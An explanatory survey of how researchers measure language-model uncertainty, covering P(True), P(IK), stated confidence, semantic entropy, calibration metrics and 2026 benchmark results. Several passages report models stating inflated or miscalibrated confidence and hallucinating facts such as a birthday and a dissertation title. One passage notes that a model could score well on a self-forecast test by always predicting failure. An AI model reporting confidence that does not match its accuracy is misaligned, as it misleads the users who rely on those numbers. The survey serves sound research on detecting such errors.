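# Measuring whether a language model knows what it does not know: stated confidence, self-reflective rationales, semantic entropy and mutual information

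## What it means for a language model to be uncertain

Uncertainty quantification for language models means giving each of a model's answers a number that shows how far to trust it. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions by continuing a conversation. They write false answers in the same confident tone as true ones, so readers can't use tone to tell them apart. One remedy is to check each answer against the web or a second model. Uncertainty quantification instead relies on signs of uncertainty in the model itself, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025).

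The strongest models of late 2026 still need such checks. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software, the most accurate model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79% of the questions correctly. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, so declining to answer when a model lacks the knowledge seems to be a different ability from having the knowledge.

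### How a model arrives at an answer

Software first cuts text into tokens, pieces that often run to three or four characters. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, which yields a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer s to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

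P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. At temperature 0.1 the likelier token comes up about 98% of the time, and at temperature 2 about 55%. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers at temperature 1 to see how much a model's answers vary, and one at 0.1, which they treat as its best answer.

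The probability of a whole answer depends on its length as well as on the model's confidence. A twenty-token sentence in which every token had probability 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.12. A three-token answer with probability 0.6 at each step has a higher total, about 0.22, even though each of its tokens was less probable. Researchers therefore often average the logarithm of the probability over the tokens. Farquhar and colleagues do this too, but admit that the correction has little theory behind it, despite some success in practice.

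A deeper problem is that these probabilities describe how text tends to continue. A model masters spelling and grammar because they follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but no pattern would let it work out a stranger's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each answer had the right format, which is the part a model can learn from other people's birthdays. The paper's analysis also gives a rough lower limit for such errors. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

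Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that users overestimate how accurate model answers are, and that they trust answers more when the explanations are longer, even when the extra length doesn't make the answers more accurate.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement by a model, whatever the cause. When Kalai and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. The title is plausible for a computer scientist of that period, but both it and the year are wrong.

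Farquhar and colleagues think the word "hallucination" covers too many different failures, so they focus on one, which they call confabulation. A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws. Their example is a medical question about the target of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug that acts on G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. When asked the same question in the same words, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, which is a different mutation. A blog post by the Oxford group behind the work, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gives a practical test, which is to ask again with another seed and see whether the answer changes.

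Some wrong answers pass that test. If a model's training text often repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model may repeat it in every sample, which makes it a stable error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a model's best answer to a question, draw fifteen more at temperature 0.5, and count a wrong answer as stable only if all sixteen mean the same thing.

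Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a set of science questions. As the models grew, errors that varied between repeated answers to the same question became much rarer, while errors that stayed the same held level or rose slightly. If that pattern carries over to newer and larger models, methods that resample answers and rely on variation between them will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

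Commercial chatbots also still vary in their answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent. An outside tester cannot easily tell whether such an inconsistency came from random sampling or from a change the company made overnight.

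### What the model lacks and what the question leaves open

A language model may give different answers to the same question because it doesn't know the answer or because the question has several right answers. If a model answers "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" with 1887, 1889 and 1891 on three tries, it lacks a fact, because only 1889 is right. If it answers "Name a moon of Jupiter" with Io, Europa and Ganymede, all three answers are correct.

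Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data or access to an encyclopedia can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the correct answers themselves. The usual example, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also gives, is a fair coin, where more data cannot improve on a forecast of 50% heads. In question answering, the variation more often comes from a question that is ambiguous or has many right answers. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model may know the answer and still produce several valid responses.

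Only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, is closely tied to hallucination. A detector that only counts different answers will therefore raise false alarms on questions with several correct answers, such as a request to name a moon of Jupiter. Farquhar and colleagues say their analysis does not separate epistemic uncertainty from this second kind. That does little harm on trivia questions with one accepted answer, but would do more on open-ended requests.

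The distinction also affects how to respond to uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends looking up the facts or training further when the uncertainty is epistemic, and abstaining when it is aleatoric. Abstaining makes sense when a question is too vague to answer, but not for the question about moons, where any of the model's answers would have been acceptable.

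### Where doubt can show

The most direct way to gauge a model's uncertainty is to ask it for a percentage along with its answer. That percentage is the model's stated confidence. This method works with any chatbot and needs only one answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that it mixes the question of whether the model has any internal signal of its uncertainty with the question of whether it puts that signal into words accurately. Some researchers train models to express their uncertainty more accurately. One such method, SaySelf, also has the model explain what it is unsure of.

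Doubt can also show in how a model's answers vary when someone samples the same question several times. The standard measure of such spread is entropy, which for answers with probabilities p is

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model always answers the sotorasib question with either G12C or G12D. If each comes up half the time, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest value possible with two answers. If one comes up nine times out of ten, the entropy falls to 0.33. If the model always gives the same answer, the entropy is zero, whether or not that answer is right.

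Naive entropy measures the spread of exact wordings, so it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers even though they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring the spread.

The last place to look is in how the model reacts to its own earlier answers. Someone asks the question, puts the answer into the prompt, and asks again. Mutual information measures how much the first answer X reveals about the second answer Y:

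I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Suppose a model answers G12C half the time and G12D half the time in both rounds. If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, all four combinations have probability 0.25 and the mutual information is zero. If the second always matches the first, the mutual information is 0.69, and if it matches nine times in ten, 0.37. Entropy is 0.69 in each round in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect whether the first answer influences the second. The hope is that this influence indicates missing knowledge, since a model that knows Jupiter's moons should not change its distribution of answers after seeing "Io" in the prompt.

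Kang and colleagues also list methods that use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These methods require access to the activations, which users of most commercial chatbots do not have.

### Scoring a measure of doubt

Researchers test any such signal by collecting answers, marking each one right or wrong, and comparing the marks with the confidence the method gave. If a method produces entropy instead, low entropy counts as high confidence. The table below shows five invented answers, three right and two wrong, and three sets of confidence scores for them.

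| Answer | Outcome | Inflated | Adjusted | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B | right | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | wrong | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| D | right | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| E | wrong | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after the first stage of training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred responses.

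Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

With one bin above 0.5 and one below, all the Inflated confidences fall in the upper bin. Their average is 0.94 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.34. In the Adjusted column, A and B average 0.925 against an accuracy of 1, while C, D and E average one third and one of the three is right. The lower bin therefore adds nothing, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.075, or 0.03. The Flat column has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't show which answers are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) warns against relying on ECE alone for this reason. ECE also depends on the choice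 of bins. With a separate bin for every answer, the Adjusted column's ECE rises from 0.03 to 0.29. Five answers are far too few for a serious estimate, but the choice of bins also affects ECE in larger samples.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is calculated without bins. For the Inflated column it is (0.02² + 0.04² + 0.94² + 0.08² + 0.90²) / 5, or about 0.34, and nearly all of that comes from the two wrong answers.

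The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30 and stating 0.5 gives 0.25. Without the squares, the score would reward overstating confidence, because stating 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and stating 1 would give only 0.30.

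AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence scores. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins. Three right and two wrong answers make six pairs. In the Inflated column, the bet loses only on D against C, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In the Flat column, every pair is a tie and counts as half a win, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

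AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve, describes what a user would gain if the model declined to answer when uncertain. It is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least certain are refused one by one. For the Inflated column, accuracy on the top one, two, three, four and five answers is 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.60, so AURAC is 0.80. A perfect ranking would score only 0.87, because two of the five answers are wrong. AURAC therefore depends partly on the model's accuracy, which makes it a poor basis for comparing detectors across different models.

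| Score | Inflated | Adjusted | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, two bins (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| AURAC (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The Inflated confidences rank the answers exactly as well as the Adjusted ones, but they are badly calibrated. Their Brier score is worse even than that of the Flat column, which doesn't rank the answers at all. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) states the general rule that any change to the confidences that strictly preserves their order leaves AUROC unchanged, but can improve or worsen the Brier score.

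Which property matters depends on how the confidence is used. A company that sends the least certain fifth of its chatbot's answers to a human needs only a good ranking, but anyone who acts on the confidence number needs calibration. Kalai and colleagues propose tests with a stated penalty for mistakes. In the simplest version, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and "I don't know" scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. Under that rule, a model with the confidences in the Inflated column answers every question and scores one point. With those in the Adjusted column, it answers only A and B and scores two.

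Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployed systems, and complain that developers neglect calibration. They looked at public reports on nine recent model families and found no calibration results. The complaint is fair, but bad calibration is easier to fix than bad ranking. With enough graded answers, a developer can rescale inflated confidences into sensible ones, as the step from the Inflated to the Adjusted column does. Rescaling cannot lift D above C if it keeps the order. Farquhar and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both judge their detectors by AUROC, which suits scores such as entropy that are not probabilities. A percentage that a model writes for a person to read must also pass the calibration tests.

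## Asking a model how sure it is

A language model can state its confidence before it answers a question, in the same reply as the answer, or afterwards. Researchers use four main methods to get a confidence figure: P(True) and P(IK), which take it from inside the model, and two others that use only the numbers or words the model writes. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) calls these two kinds of access open-box and closed-box. Companies don't always reveal their chatbots' token probabilities, so outsiders often have only the text.

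### Four methods and their prompts

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first sample an answer to a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" They then write a new prompt with the question, the model's answer after the words "Proposed Answer:", and the text "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False". The prompt ends with "The proposed answer is:", so the next token should be one of the two letters. If the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.8, P(True) is 0.8. When a company hides its model's token probabilities, a researcher can still estimate P(True) by asking many times and counting how often the model picks "True".

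A variant of the prompt lists five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them, which lets the model compare that answer with the others. In the paper's example, the question is who the third US president was. The list includes Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, and the proposed answer is James Monroe.

P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a forecast of whether the model can answer a question, made before it writes anything. Kadavath and colleagues add a small component, a value head, that outputs one number after the model has read the last token of the question. To train it, they draw 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 are right, the question enters the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the head learns to output about two thirds. The training also changes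 the rest of the model, so only someone with access to its weights can use the method.

The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out a weakness in the labels to the team. If the task is to name any composite number from 1 to 100, a model that picks at random is right about three times in four. Its P(IK) should be about 0.75, even if it does not know what a composite number is.

Asking for a number is much simpler. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tell the model to "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, and to write nothing else. In another version, the model gives two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers keep the guess it rated most probable. This idea comes from research in psychology showing that people become less overconfident after considering other possible answers. A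 two-stage version asks for the answer first and the probability in a second message.

A model can also choose from a list of phrases to express its confidence. In Tian and colleagues' prompt, the list runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted the phrases into probabilities in two ways. One uses a survey in which 123 people gave the probability that each phrase suggests to them. The other uses a separate set of graded answers, so that if 60% of the answers marked "Likely" are right, "Likely" counts as 0.6.

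| Method | When the model gives it | What the researcher uses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | after an answer | probability of the token for "True" | token probabilities, or many repeated samples |
| P(IK) | before any answer | output of an added value head | the model's weights |
| Number | usually with or after an answer | the written percentage | text only |
| Words | usually with or after an answer | the phrase, converted to a probability | text only |

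### Early experiments, 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of which had only been pretrained. The largest gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options by letter. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. The list of brainstormed answers helped more on short questions than on programming tasks and mathematical word problems.

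Every model was also better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging its own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the line between what it would accept and reject, or that the model is overconfident about them. Later work has tried to tell such explanations apart.

P(IK) worked well on the kind of question it was trained on, but its performance on other kinds was uneven. The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed. Neither version was trained on the school mathematics problems.

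| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The trivia-only version was badly calibrated on most of the other tasks. On story completion it gave low values to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. But it responded sensibly to new information. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question.

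Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write its confidence next to its answer. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths there differ so much from people's that it couldn't succeed by copying human expressions of doubt. They labeled each training answer with GPT-3's accuracy on questions of the same type. If GPT-3 got 19% of one type right, every answer of that type was labeled 19%, including answers to easy questions.

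After about 10,000 training examples, mostly addition and subtraction, GPT-3 was tested on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 100. Its stated confidence had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.22, compared with 0.37 for the probability of the answer's own tokens and 0.34 for a constant guess. The skill carried over much less well to multiplication and division, where stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess at 0.153, and the token probability did best at 0.104. GPT-3 expressed its confidence about as well in words as in numbers. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" did very slightly better than "low" and "high", which suggests that GPT-3 had learned to use the words as a code for its accuracy, without depending on their ordinary meaning.

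Tian and colleagues then showed that chatbots could state useful probabilities without any special training. They tested five models on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. For comparison, they estimated the model's own probability by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed with the most common answer. The table shows the ECE of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, so these figures are best compared only with each other.

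| Source of the confidence | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Number, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Words, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Words, values fitted to graded answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Asking for a number roughly halved the calibration error on trivia, and asking for four guesses cut it sharply on science. For those two subjects, the main benefit was that confidence matched accuracy more closely, since the ranking of answers hardly changed. On a measure similar to AURAC, ChatGPT scored 0.869 on trivia with sampling and 0.879 with a stated number. On science, it scored 0.752 with sampling and 0.744 with a stated number.

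Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) were more pessimistic in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They tested models on eight sets of questions, most of which require reasoning or professional knowledge. The models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, which they attributed to models imitating how people talk about confidence. Averaged over the eight sets, GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost useless. GPT-4 did better, with an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63.

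A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence never varies. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems and gave 100% confidence every time, for an ECE of only 0.064.

Xiong and colleagues also tried self-probing, which asks "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" in a separate chat session. They hoped that models, like people, would find mistakes more easily in an answer that doesn't appear to be their own. Self-probing helped GPT-4 most consistently, while asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5, but none of the prompts raised AUROC much. Resampling raised it more. Drawing five answers from GPT-3.5 and measuring how often they agreed increased average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73, and from 0.55 to 0.93 on the school mathematics problems.

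The two 2023 papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they asked different questions. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated numbers were better calibrated than agreement among samples, mostly on factual recall, while Xiong and colleagues tested whether stated numbers were good enough to catch errors, mostly on reasoning. Stated confidence could be better calibrated than sample agreement and still not be good enough to catch errors.

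### Stated confidence in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July 2026. Their 200 multiple-choice questions come in four types, and they keep them private so that no model can train on them. One type tests spatial reasoning, for example where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Another requires exact calculation. A third asks for a specific word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a certain Harry Potter chapter. The last type is practically unknowable, like the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

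Each model was prompted to answer with a letter and give its confidence as "a whole number from 0 to 100", where "25 means you are guessing randomly among the 4 options". Each model answered every question three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

Someone who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If they always state 25% confidence, their expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875, which the benchmark uses as its baseline. Five of the 15 models did worse. The last column of the table adds the score each model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

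| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
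| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores are weak evidence for this, because Claude Opus 4.6 leads only before rounding, and by less than the scores vary between runs. But Opus 4.6 reached the same rounded score with fewer right answers, because its stated confidences lowered its score by 0.079 from the constant-confidence level, compared with 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between accuracy and calibration is clearer among the less accurate participants. The human volunteer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all got about 70% of the questions right, but their Brier scores were 0.105, 0.183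 and 0.213.

The baseline of 0.1875 is also harder to match than it looks. A random guesser reaches it by stating 25% every time, because it is wrong so predictably. A model that is right 60% of the time can match it only by giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Of the five models that missed the baseline, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored better than they would have with a constant confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same as it would have, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better by stating 55% every time.

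Some models still cluster their stated confidence at the high end, as Xiong and colleagues saw. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were right more often as its confidence rose. On the unknowable questions, models tended to state 25% but guessed right more often than that. The prompt's explanation of what 25 means may have encouraged this.

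*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), a narrower test that includes some newer models, had six models match answers to their writers' ages and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the correlation was a weak 0.12. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, between −0.14 and −0.27, so these models tended to be more confident when wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no significant correlation. Each model mostly kept to its own narrow range, averaging around 62 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88 for DeepSeek V4, so stated confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly here even though its preview version tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, so reliable stated confidence on one task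 doesn't guarantee it on another.

Stated numbers no longer have a clear advantage over token probabilities. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared them on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, confidence stated in words, and confidence stated as a number. Models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found a similar language gap on exam questions. In African languages, the ECE was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. The advantage that Tian and colleagues found in 2023 therefore seems to depend on the model, the language and the type of question.

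### Where the overconfidence comes from

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The base versions had completed only the first stage of training, while the instruction-tuned versions had also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations. The paper used MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and took the probability a model gave each option's letter as its confidence in that option.

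The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned models with the same prompt. Putting the question in chat format, in which markers separate the user's text from the model's, raised it to 0.22. Most of the loss of calibration therefore came from instruction tuning. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with instruction tuning and another 1.1 with the chat format.

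A likely reason, according to Tian and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the answers people prefer instead of matching how often each answer occurs. In a small experiment, Kadavath and colleagues had found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their own instruction-trained model on three tests, which suggests that its probabilities had become too extreme but still carried useful information.

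Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether it matters who appears to have given the answer. They inserted each of the four options in turn. In one version, the option appears as the model's own reply, and the user asks "how confident are you that your answer is correct?" In the other, the option is part of the user's message, and the question refers to "the answer". They measured confidence with P(True), a percentage, and seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average ECE.

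| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Instruction-tuned, answer shown as the model's | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Instruction-tuned, answer shown as the user's | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Average confidence was higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for confidence stated as a percentage and 27 for confidence stated in words. The effect varied widely between models: for stated percentages, it was 35 points with the larger Qwen model and under 2 with the larger Llama. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods, respectively.

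Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, should have the opposite effect and make a model more confident in a user's answer. The authors think that a model implicitly trusts its own output. But the researchers had inserted the answers, most of which the model had not worked out, so at least part of the overconfidence must come from the way the conversation labels the text. Chat training may teach a model to express confidence in any text labeled as its own. Base models have no such cue because, as Kadavath and colleagues noted, a language model normally can't tell its own tokens from someone else's.

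To apply the remedy, a developer only has to paste the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. But the table probably overstates the benefit. Three of the four inserted options are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option will improve the ECE. Models gave right and wrong answers similar confidence, and the new framing lowers both. With it, the confidences for the four options still added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method, when they should add up to 100%. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options, where this objection is weaker.

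A model's belief in its answer may also explain part of the bias. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) looked at questions that a model had got wrong and compared its confidence in its own wrong answer with its confidence in another model's. Its confidence in its own answer was 0.044 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and about the same as its confidence in the correct answer. A model may favour an answer because it matches what it would have said, whoever appears to have written it. Confidence also depended on phrasing, differing by about 0.15 between the standard form of a correct answer and an alternative form.

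Familiarity with the subject also influences a model's stated confidence. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence ratings with how famous the subject of each question was and with whether the model had known the fact beforehand. Models tended to give a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with fame and 0.21 with knowledge. For Claude, the two correlations were about equal, at 0.38 and 0.39. Among obscure subjects, models were slightly more confident about facts they knew, but knowing the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence.

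The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it worsened the calibration of confidence stated as percentages or words, while Terranova and colleagues found that tuning consistently improved it. Both found that tuning harms the calibration of token probabilities. Differences in study design may explain some of the conflict. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask about every option, so a model that hesitates to reject wrong answers is penalized three times per question.

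### Asking before the attempt

A forecast made before the attempt, like P(IK), can let a system skip a task it would probably fail, or pass it to a stronger model or a person. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of them were overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several frontier models became more overconfident as they went along. The models chose which tasks to take on roughly rationally given their own estimates, so their poor choices came from the estimates.

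*AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a similar test in which a model first predicts, yes or no, whether it can answer an expert-level question, then tries to answer it. The prediction counts as accurate if the model answers yes and succeeds, or no and fails. Under this rule, a model that fails nearly every question can score well by always predicting no.

Such forecasts may also have little to do with the particular model, since a model could do well by recognising questions that are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions that only A got right and 0.41 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions that only B got right and 0.41 on those that only A got right. The forecasts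 therefore reflected each model's own abilities to some extent, but a difference of 0.05 to 0.07 is small when one model got every question right and the other got every question wrong.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found even less self-knowledge when it asked models to predict their own behaviour in various situations. A model's predictions about itself correlated with its behaviour at 0.24, while the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with that same behaviour at 0.35. Frontier models from three companies had become better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not at identifying their own tendencies. The study tested predictions of behaviour, not of factual knowledge, so it doesn't show that forecasts like P(IK) are equally generic, but it gives a reason to test any self-assessment against another model's forecast.

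Training can improve these forecasts a good deal. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, have a model choose between solving a question and delegating it to a stronger system. They determine the right choice by letting the model try each question five times. A mathematics question counts as solvable if at least one attempt succeeds, but a multiple-choice science question needs three successes because a lucky guess is more likely.

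Macro F1 scores a model's choices about which questions to solve. It averages how well the model identifies solvable questions and how well it identifies unsolvable ones, so a model that always chooses to solve can't score above 0.5. Without training, four Qwen3 models scored at most slightly above that limit, between 0.49 and 0.53 on mathematics and between 0.42 and 0.46 on science.

The same model has to make the choice and solve the question, so training it to choose can damage its ability to solve. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to copy the correct choices, it kept only 13% of its original performance on mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which let the model write out its reasons and rewarded it when its choice was correct, left its performance intact. This method also raised the macro F1 of the four Qwen3 models to between 0.75 and 0.80 on mathematics and between 0.57 and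 0.67 on science.

Another of their results illustrates the same point as GPT-4's constant 100%. After one kind of training on written explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could actually solve. Yet only 79.0% of its choices were correct, compared with 81.8% if it had chosen to solve every question.

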